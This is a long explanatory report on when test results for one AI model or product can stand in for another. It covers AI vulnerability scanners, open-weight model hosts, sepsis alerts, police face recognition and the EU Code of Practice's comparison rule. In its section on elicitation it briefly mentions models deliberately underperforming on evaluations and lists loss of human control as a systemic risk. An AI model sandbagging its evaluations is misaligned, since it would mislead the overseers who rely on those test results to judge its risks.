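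curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer to have someone with access scan it with Mythos. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) recounts that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team judged that one was a low-severity flaw, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with very few mistakes. Earlier AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than those tools, and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

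Curl still had many flaws after the Mythos scan, although many people had explained the short list by saying that hardly any were left. In June the project fixed 18 vulnerabilities in a single release, a record for curl. AISLE (2026) found six of them after the Mythos scan, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. SecurityWeek reports that four of the 18 were of medium severity and the rest low. AISLE says it also found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished there, which FreeBSD's security team confirmed.

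These results show that the Mythos scans missed real flaws that another system could find, but they do not establish which system is better. Mythos scanned curl after AISLE's earlier work had removed many of the easier flaws, and still found one that AISLE had missed. AISLE then searched again and found flaws that Mythos had missed. A later search can find what earlier ones overlooked, and the amount of effort may also have differed. A fair test would give both systems the same unrepaired code and the same budget.

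The curl result gives even less support to the claim about small models. AISLE's product can use many models, which Fort says have included Anthropic's, and the announcement about curl doesn't name the models that found the six flaws. The finding is evidence about AISLE's complete system, which someone who downloads GPT-OSS-20b doesn't get.

### Commercial interests

Nearly everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest in its outcome. Anthropic benefits when people believe it has a uniquely powerful model. It gave safety as a reason for limiting access, but The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back partly because it lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. AISLE sells a system that works with any model, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model. Vidoc's article ends with an advertisement for its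 product. Semgrep concluded that language models work best when conventional software first picks out suspicious code, an approach close to what it sells.

These interests do not make the measurements wrong, but they are a reason to look at what each company measured rather than at its headline. Fort published the poor results on repaired code, which weakened the case for small models, although they also supported the case for buying a system that filters out false alarms. XBOW had early access from Anthropic and still reported that GPT-5.5 was better value for some work. Epoch AI and AISI had no security product to sell, so their findings deserve more weight.

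### Which inferences survive

The narrow claim about small models is well supported. Many cheap models can recognise a fairly simple memory error when shown the right function, and some can find it without that help if they are paired with a simple scanner. A software company that has never scanned its code with AI would probably find real flaws today with a public model, provided it can check the false alarms.

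The evidence doesn't support the claim that small models can do what Mythos Preview did. Their success at one of the four stages doesn't show that they can do the other three, and they were unreliable at rejecting false alarms. No one has shown them building a working attack on these flaws. That doesn't prove they can't, since AISLE never gave them the tools to try. But Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, built very few attacks on the Firefox flaws and on ExploitGym, which is good reason to doubt that small models could build working attacks in April 2026.

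AISI's later tests of open-weight models support the same conclusion. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short security tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated network attacks. Two months after the Mythos announcement, the best open-weight model AISI had tested still performed at the level of models that Mythos Preview had clearly outperformed. AISI made little effort to get the most out of GLM-5.2, so the results may slightly understate its ability.

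These open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. AISI cautions that this result is "not predictive" of whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so adding the lag to April 2026 is not a reliable way to predict when an open model will match Mythos Preview. The lag comes from a period before those jumps, and open models might take longer to repeat an unusually large one.

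In Vidoc's runs, Opus 4.6 found at least two of the flaws that Semgrep tested when a scaffold divided the file sensibly. It is therefore also wrong to infer from Semgrep's test that public models could not have found these flaws. It is still unclear whether Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws for the same money.

Building attacks was the most important stage for Anthropic's decision to restrict access, because attackers need a working method that defenders can do without when they repair a flaw. AISLE's results were therefore useful to defenders but gave little reason to think that attackers already had a substitute for Mythos Preview.

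## Systems in use that differ from the system tested

People in the Mythos dispute could see that they were comparing different models. But a buyer may not realize that a product differs from a system that did well in a test when the two share a name or do the same job. The company running the product may have set it up differently, a fault may have appeared since the test, or the product may handle a different mix of people.

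### One open-weight model, many hosts

Many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a hosting company instead of running it themselves. According to *Token Arena* (2026), 20 or more hosts commonly serve a popular model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and each host often offers two or more versions. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) distinguishes the model from the service customers use, because the same named model can behave differently depending on where and when someone calls it.

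In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b on the same thirty competition maths problems 32 times at each of eleven hosts, with the reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts scored 93.3% (28 of the 30 problems), Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0% and CompactifAI 36.7% (11 problems).

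The Spanish company Multiverse Computing owns CompactifAI and used it to offer compressed copies of open models, which it advertised as keeping their original accuracy. Azure's problem was an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. That version ignored the reasoning setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. Microsoft fixed this, and Azure scored 93.3% in the new results Artificial Analysis published on 20 August. Anyone who had tested the model only on Azure a week earlier would have underrated it, and could not have found the cause in their own code.

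The differences remained a year later. Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosts with a reference copy, which it ran itself from the official weights at the precision the developer recommends. Its three tests cover tool use, hard academic questions and recall from long documents, and it reports each host's average score as a percentage of the reference copy's. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, but some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool use, compared with 37% for the reference.

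In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed fifteen hosts of gpt-oss-120b. Their overall accuracy ranged from 78% of the reference at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon. Together AI, one of the six leaders on the maths problems in 2025, was at 81%. The tests were different, so this doesn't prove that Together AI's service got worse or Amazon's got better, but the 2025 maths scores did not predict the new ranking well.

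The overall figure can hide a serious weakness. A host that scores 22% on tool use, where the reference scores 37%, keeps only 59% of the model's accuracy on that test, but its average is still 86% if it matches the reference on the other two. For a firm building an agent that depends on tools, the 59% is the more relevant figure. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* explains that the tests favour harder questions and leave out categories that separate hosts poorly, so the gaps are probably smaller in everyday use.

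### Why identical weights give different answers

Hosts often compress a model's weights to save memory and run it faster, which is called quantisation. A weight stored in 16 bits can take up to 65,536 values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16, so the host has to round it. Rounding changes the model a little, and sometimes a lot. But the original weights can also be low precision, as with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with most of its weights in a 4-bit format.

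Limits on the length of an answer can lower scores as much. Some hosts of the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cut it off before it had finished reasoning, and those with the strictest limits scored no more than half as high as the reference on the academic questions. For both GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the lowest-scoring hosts produced about half as many tokens as the reference, so their customers had the same weights as the system tested but less computation.

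Other faults come from the code that passes text to and from the model. A chat template turns a conversation into one long string, with markers that show where each speaker begins. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a strict format, which the host's software has to recognise. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 in which Moonshot's own service made more than 1,200 valid tool calls, while the first run on vLLM produced 218.

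Most of the failures occurred because vLLM had dropped the setting that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. Without that marker, the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. vLLM also turned empty messages into a list that the template printed into the prompt as stray code. It discarded some usable tool calls, too, because the model had labelled them in a slightly wrong format. Moonshot's service prevents this by correcting the labels in earlier messages. After Moonshot repaired the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

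Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service blocks these calls with a component that restricts what the model can write, and vLLM had no equivalent. So part of the reliability that people credited to Kimi K2 came from code that was not included with the weights.

Moonshot had written the test because users complained about other hosts. It sends each host the same 4,000 requests and checks how many tool calls have a valid format, and how often the host's copy calls a tool when Moonshot's does. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* gives results from November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2, including these:

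| Host | Tool calls made | Valid format | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

The agreement scores look low partly because the model's answers vary randomly between runs. When Moonshot reran its own service, the runs agreed only 84% of the time on average, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. Groq's copy scored below that threshold even though every call it made was valid, so a check of the format alone would have passed it.

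A host's good result with one model doesn't carry over to its next model, either. All of DeepInfra's calls were valid with the September model, but only 87% were valid with Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot tested the same day.

Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, and it used outside test results to promote its own service in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). Moonshot also treats its own service's behaviour as correct by definition. *DiFR* (2025), which audited hosts of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, cautions that a host may differ from a reference because of a harmless choice, such as a different chat template, rather than worse answers. This objection applies less to the count of invalid tool calls, since a program can't run them.

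According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, customers caused a significant share of the odd benchmark scores they reported by using the wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each word. Moonshot locked those settings on its own service but still found widespread differences between its service and other hosts'.

### Faults in the developer's own service

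Customers who buy access to a closed model directly from its developer avoid careless hosts, but the service can still change. The o3 preview and the released o3 were different models. In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's customers got worse answers from models that Anthropic had not changed.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second error, on one type of chip, occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so a reply in English might contain a few Thai characters. Third, a shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

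How badly customers were affected depended on where they had bought access. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of the total through Amazon and stayed below 0.0004% through Google. On Anthropic's own service, a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the scores were noisy. If misrouting had made a request ten percentage points less likely to succeed (an invented figure), the average over all requests would have fallen by only 1.6 points even in the worst hour. Two runs of the same unchanged system can differ by more than that. A user stuck on the wrong server would have had the full ten-point drop, so even an accurate average would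 not have described that user's experience.

In spring 2026 Claude Code got worse, although nothing was wrong with the model's weights or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to the product. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it told the model to limit its text between tool calls to 25 words, and this instruction lowered the scores of two Opus models by 3% on one evaluation.

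Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The changes never affected people who called the same models through its API, so a benchmark run through the API would have measured the model accurately but given the wrong result for Claude Code.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

With hosted models, the system in use at least starts from the same weights as the system tested. Hospitals, however, have bought products that share only a purpose with the system in the news. Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, saves lives, so many American hospitals use software that scores each patient's risk and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

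The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems, is one of the most widely used sepsis prediction models. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents and other reports, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

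At the threshold the hospital used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of stays without sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, so the model caught about 840 cases, missed about 1,700 and raised about 6,100 false alarms. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Epic's figures differ from Michigan's partly because the two sides defined sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which don't record the onset of illness in a way that helps doctors. In terms of the transfer conditions, the two sides tested different tasks.

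A year later, in 2022, Adams and colleagues reported much better results for a different system in *Nature Medicine*. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. In a companion study, Henry and colleagues found that TREWS had flagged 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases.

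The figures of 82% and 33% don't measure exactly how much better TREWS is, because the hospitals, thresholds and definitions of sepsis all differed. The lower death rate may also have other causes, since nobody assigned patients at random and staff who answer alerts quickly may give better care in other ways. Even if TREWS did save lives, a hospital with Epic's model had no reason to expect the same result, because it had bought a different model. AI could predict sepsis in 2022, but that didn't show whether the product most of these hospitals had installed could do so.

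Michigan's result also didn't show how well Epic's model would perform elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can train further on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The sites still differed a good deal:

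| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The third column shows why one hospital shouldn't copy another's threshold, even though a threshold is the easiest thing to copy. Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's 37, and Emory's staff would have to deal with many more false alarms if they used Michigan's 14.

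The last column matters because the model isn't reliable in the first hour unless a blood count has come back. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, these were 30 of every 100 cases, so a model that catches 60% of the other 70 warns staff about 42 of the original 100. The same calculation gives 54 at Emory.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee more reliable alerts. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The model also seems to do better with infections patients already have when they arrive than with those they catch in hospital, which are harder to predict, so it would do better at hospitals where most cases start in the emergency department.

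Even on one set of patients, the model's measured performance depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area. The same model scores gave an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition the model was trained on, its AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

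These better results don't apply to every hospital that uses "the Epic Sepsis Model". According to Epic, 95 organisations used the second version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the first. All four sites in Wong and colleagues' 2026 study had trained the model on their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs without that training.

### Police face recognition in Britain

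British police use face recognition in different ways and with software from different companies. In live face recognition, software compares the faces of passers-by on camera with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer searches a database for faces similar to one in an image from an investigation. Both kinds of software give each pair of faces a similarity score and report a possible match if the score passes a threshold.

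London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use a facial recognition algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, published in 2023 by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports a test of this algorithm. At a match threshold of 0.6, the live system recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list, it gave a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold, but at lower thresholds the system was more likely to give a false alert for black people than for others.

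In December 2025 the government published NPL's test of another algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, which police use to search the Police National Database. At one of the lower thresholds tested, these were the shares of searches that returned a possible match when the person was not in the database:

| Group | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
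| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

In 10,000 such searches, the system would wrongly produce a candidate about 4 times if the people were white, and about 990 times if they were black women. Someone who remembered only that NPL had tested police face recognition and found no significant bias would have been badly wrong about this system. Applying the December figures to NEC's cameras would be just as wrong.

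The two reports don't show how the algorithms would rank in the same job, because each company has its own threshold scale and a live watchlist is much smaller than the national database. But they do show that a result for one algorithm at one threshold is weak evidence of how another algorithm, or the same one at a lower threshold, will perform.

Police forces can also change the threshold after a test. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the national database's threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. An officer is supposed to check each candidate, which should catch some of the errors, but NPL's figures don't measure how many.

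### What a local check must contain

A check on the system in use has to begin by identifying the exact version. For a hosted model, that means the model's name, host, weight precision, chat template, output limit and reasoning setting. For Epic's software, it means whether it is the first or second version and which patients' records it was trained on. Testers should also use the product that everyone else gets. After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build, because many had been using a version for testing new features.

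The data should come from the place where the system will be used. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's model silently for almost six months, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. This kept the scores from influencing which patients counted as sepsis cases. Under the usual research definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor orders cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly.

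A local test also needs enough of the cases that matter. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 5,000 visits to see 100 cases. If the model catches 60 of those, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Measuring rare errors requires even larger samples. A police force that sees no false match in 1,000 searches can rule out a false match rate above about 0.3%, but not a rate of 0.1%. It needs that many searches for each group whose error rate it wants to know.

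Testers have to measure errors at the threshold staff will use. An AUC averages over every possible threshold, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts its nurses will get in a shift. If a hospital or police force later changes the threshold, it needs error rates measured at the new one.

Finally, someone has to repeat the check after each update. Moonshot AI's full set of tests took about 15 hours on two large servers, which a hosting company can afford but many of its customers can't. A customer can rerun a smaller set of its own tasks, but this will detect only large changes. If a system solves about 80% of tasks, two separate runs of 100 tasks will often differ by five or six points by chance. To have a good chance of noticing a real drop of three points, the customer would need nearly 3,000 tasks in each run. Since hosts don't always announce their updates, repeating the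 check on a schedule as well is safer. After faults of its own, Anthropic decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers its customers use.

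## Rules that accept evidence from another model

Thorough tests of a new AI model are expensive and take weeks, and developers release new versions every few months. Some regulators and laboratories therefore accept evidence about one model in place of tests on another. Their rules have to define when two models are similar enough, and the transfer conditions are an attempt to do this.

### The EU's comparison test

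The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, because these models could cause harm on a very large scale. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security.

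Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Every signatory has to assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Appendix 2 lets a developer skip part of the work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an accepted model, called the safe reference model. The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model may qualify for manipulation but not for cyber attacks.

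Appendix 2.1 sets three conditions for the reference model. The model must have been on the market before the chapter came out, or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must have "sufficient visibility" into its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. There must also be no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

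The visibility rule prevents a developer from treating its lack of information about another model as evidence. The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility only into its own models and models for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A rival's closed model is therefore very unlikely to qualify as a reference. Even an open-weight model may not qualify automatically, since a full assessment may need more than the weights.

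The date rule is much weaker. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so o3 meets the rule even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. Months of public use without a disaster are some evidence that a model is safe, but they are poor evidence about rare catastrophes.

Under Appendix 2.2, the new model then has to pass three comparisons with the reference:

1. Risk scenarios. After looking for ways in which the new model could cause the harm, the developer does not foresee any that differ materially from those for the reference.
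2. Benchmark scores. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. Known differences. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or affordances (what the model's set-up lets it do, such as use tools) that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. It also has no other good reason to think the risk is greater.

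Appendix 2.2 requires a developer that uses the comparison to explain in its report to the AI Office how both models meet every condition. The developer must therefore state the assumptions behind the comparison, as Pearl and Bareinboim wanted researchers to do, which gives officials specific claims to challenge.

The word "known" is still a weakness, because a developer that looks carelessly will know of few differences. The required search for risk scenarios helps, but how thorough it is depends on the developer.

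### How wide a safety margin has to be

The Code requires developers to allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". It gives no figure, but the statistics of benchmark scores give some idea of how wide the margin would need to be.

Suppose that a reference model solves 60 of 100 benchmark tasks and a new model solves 58. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

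$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percentage points. The new model looks 2 points weaker, but a one-sided 95% bound would allow it to be about 9 points stronger. With 2,000 tasks and the same percentages, the bound falls to less than 1 point. A small benchmark can therefore support the comparison only if the new model scores far below the reference.

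If applied strictly, the requirement to score no higher on any benchmark would reject most models that are exactly as safe as their reference. When two models are equally capable, each has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one test, so the new model would score lower on all of five independent tests only about 3% of the time. Applying the rule loosely, with a generous idea of what counts as negligible, could let through models that are slightly more dangerous.

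Adding more tasks would not fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. The statistical studies of benchmark scores found that ordinary scores are poor at predicting a new or specialised ability, and such an ability may be what makes a model dangerous.

### A weaker model with new tools

In this invented example, a developer wants to skip outside testing of a new model for cyber risk, using last year's model as the reference. Customers could use last year's model only in a chat window. The new model is smaller and cheaper, but it comes with a command line, a debugger and permission to work for hours without supervision.

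| | Reference | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Security quiz | 71% | 63% |
| Short programming tasks | 64% | 55% |
| Spotting a flaw in a single function | 58% | 47% |
| Tools in the product | none | command line, debugger |
| Working attacks on 100 known flaws, with the product's own tools | 2 | 35 |

The developer has run only the three short benchmarks, without tools. The new model scores at least 8 points lower on each, so it passes the benchmark comparison. The last row shows what a longer test would find.

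The new model can still fail because of known differences from the reference model. The developer knows about the tools because it added them, and could easily foresee that they might help with cyber attacks, as Project Naptime's tools had helped GPT-4 Turbo. The new model might also fail the comparison of risk scenarios, since it could carry out many steps of an attack alone, while the reference model could only advise a person.

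The same model might still qualify under the rule for manipulation, because a debugger does little to help a model deceive voters. Its developer could then skip the extra work for that risk.

### What a qualifying model is excused from

The largest exemption concerns outside evaluation. Appendix 3.5 normally requires qualified independent evaluators to test a model, but not for a risk on which it is similarly safe or safer. After release, the developer also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model for research on that risk. That access normally includes a version with the fewest safeguards, which outsiders can rarely get any other way.

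A model that qualifies for every risk its developer has identified is also exempt from the six-monthly update the AI Office otherwise receives about a company's most capable models. The developer also does not have to publish a summary of its safety report on a qualifying model.

The developer still has to assess the risks, run its own evaluations, report to the AI Office before release and report serious incidents. Accepting evidence from another model reduces testing and transparency mainly by limiting outsiders' ability to check the developer's work, so an error in the comparison may go unnoticed for longer.

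A reference can lose its status, for example if it turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. A developer that relied on it then has six months to find another suitable reference or complete all the work it had skipped. Samwald and colleagues also list a serious incident involving a similar model among the grounds for updating a safety report within a reasonable time. But a model could still stay on sale for much of those six months without an outside test, even though the main evidence for its safety no longer holds.

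A reference model must have completed the full assessment, but the Code does not specify whether an assessment with exempted parts counts. If it does, a model that used the exemptions could later serve as a reference itself, and small increases could add up. If ten successive models each scored one point above the last, every change could pass as negligible, although the tenth model would score ten points above the only fully tested one.

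### Testing as hard as an attacker would

A comparison between two models means little if neither test showed what the models can do. The Code requires the benchmarks in the comparison to meet its general rules for evaluations. Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model and to guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They can vary the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts, or fine-tune the model.

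At a minimum, the developer's elicitation must be as good as what people who might misuse the model could do in the relevant scenario, and it must match the expected use, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools.

In the example above, the developer tested a model without tools and sold it with them. If it had followed Appendix 3.2, it would have given the new model its debugger during the benchmarks, and the scores might well have exceeded the reference model's. The benchmark comparison is a weak safeguard when developers take "light-weight" to mean they can test without the tools customers get.

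The expected use includes ways people already use similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out that its own model will be used the same way. So if a rival's customers connect the rival's model to a debugger, the developer may also have to test its own model with one.

The Code also asks developers to gather "model-independent information", which can inform the assessment of more than one model. It may come from studies, records of past incidents, forecasts, interviews with experts, or a survey of what other models on the market can do. Developers use it to identify risks and design their tests. A report that one laboratory's model can find flaws in web browsers would be a good reason for another laboratory to test its own model for that ability.

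This information doesn't replace an evaluation of the model itself. The Code sets different standards for using evidence to raise a concern and to dismiss one. When looking for risks, a developer can count another model as "similar" by assuming from public information that the two models' capabilities are materially the same. To skip an outside evaluation, the developer needs a reference model that it knows well and three successful comparisons.

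### Enforcement in 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's page still shows the July 2025 text of the Code.

Later that month the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties. A developer that had skipped outside evaluation because of the comparison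 would presumably have to justify doing so in its reply.

The public can't easily tell how often developers use the comparison, because the justification goes to the AI Office and a qualifying model needs no published summary. Some developers have had a template for it since August 2025, when METR (2025) included a section on similarly safe or safer models in an example framework. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the research group FAR.AI's website, the speaker calls the idea "a pretty broad ranging clause" that helps keep the Code focused on the frontier. This focus is its main attraction, because evaluators are scarce and testing a model that is clearly weaker than last year's models takes time away from testing the strongest ones.

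One objection is that developers judge their own exemptions, since they choose the benchmarks and decide what counts as negligible, minor or material. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, makes the broader criticism that compliance still rests partly on companies' own criteria. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, including when a developer stops testing, without telling developers which choice to make. For the comparison test, requiring developers to publish the reference, the benchmarks and the margin would help most.

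### Laboratories' rules for small improvements

Laboratories made similar rules for themselves before the Code existed. From October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training computation with the efficiency of the training method, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation.

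Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, judging it an incremental improvement on Claude Opus 4 that did not require a new comprehensive assessment. Anthropic ran many of the tests anyway and kept the same safeguards. This use of evidence from another model was fairly safe because Anthropic knew both models well and released them less than three months apart.

A threshold based on training can miss capability gains from other sources. Davidson and colleagues estimate that one good scaffold could improve a model more than a fourfold increase in training computation would, without changing its weights. The six-month rule would eventually catch such a gain, but an attacker might adopt the scaffold within days.

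Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with Version 3, which relies on regular risk reports that can cover several models. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic still decides whether a difference is significant.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 applies to any release with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. OpenAI's examples include every new frontier model it plans to release, and any updated or distilled model (a smaller one trained on a larger one's outputs) with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. An existing model can also need a new assessment if OpenAI releases its weights or adds significant features. This rule handles the model with the new debugger better than one based on training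 would, but OpenAI has to do some testing to notice an unexpected gain before the rule can apply.

### Substantial equivalence in American medicine

American regulators have used comparisons with older products for much longer and on a much larger scale. Since 1976, companies have been able to sell many kinds of medical device after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. This route is known as 510(k) clearance. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them through 510(k).

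The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is different, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This test is structured much like the EU test, with intended use in place of risk scenarios.

The route can work well when the company also tests its own product. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage, after a trial with 900 patients. Two years later the FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as the predicate. In its developer's own trial, EyeArt had detected 96% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly identified 88% of those without it. IDx-DR's success established what kind of test EyeArt should pass, but the evidence that EyeArt passed came from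 its own trial.

Many clearances involve no such trial, and a company can choose a rival's product as its predicate while knowing little about how that product works. The EU's visibility rule would seldom permit the same kind of comparison with a closed AI model.

Critics also point to chains of predicates. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2023 that more than a third of the cleared AI devices they traced descended from devices without AI. Each step may have looked small to the FDA, even though the last device used quite different technology from the first. Small losses in performance can also add up. If each device detected 2% fewer cases than its predicate, then after ten steps a device would detect only about 82% as many as the original.

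The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, made a more basic criticism in 2011. It said that equivalence to an original device doesn't establish that a new one is safe and effective if nobody ever established that the original was. The institute recommended replacing the 510(k) process, but the FDA declined. Supporters reply that the process gets useful products to patients sooner, and that most devices cleared this way have caused no serious trouble. That argument is reasonable for a modest change to a familiar product, but much weaker for AI software, whose performance can change from one hospital to the next, as happened with Epic's sepsis model.

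### When a rival has released the same capability

Under a marginal-risk clause, a developer accepts that its model may be dangerous but argues that releasing it would add little harm because a rival's model already offers the same capability.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

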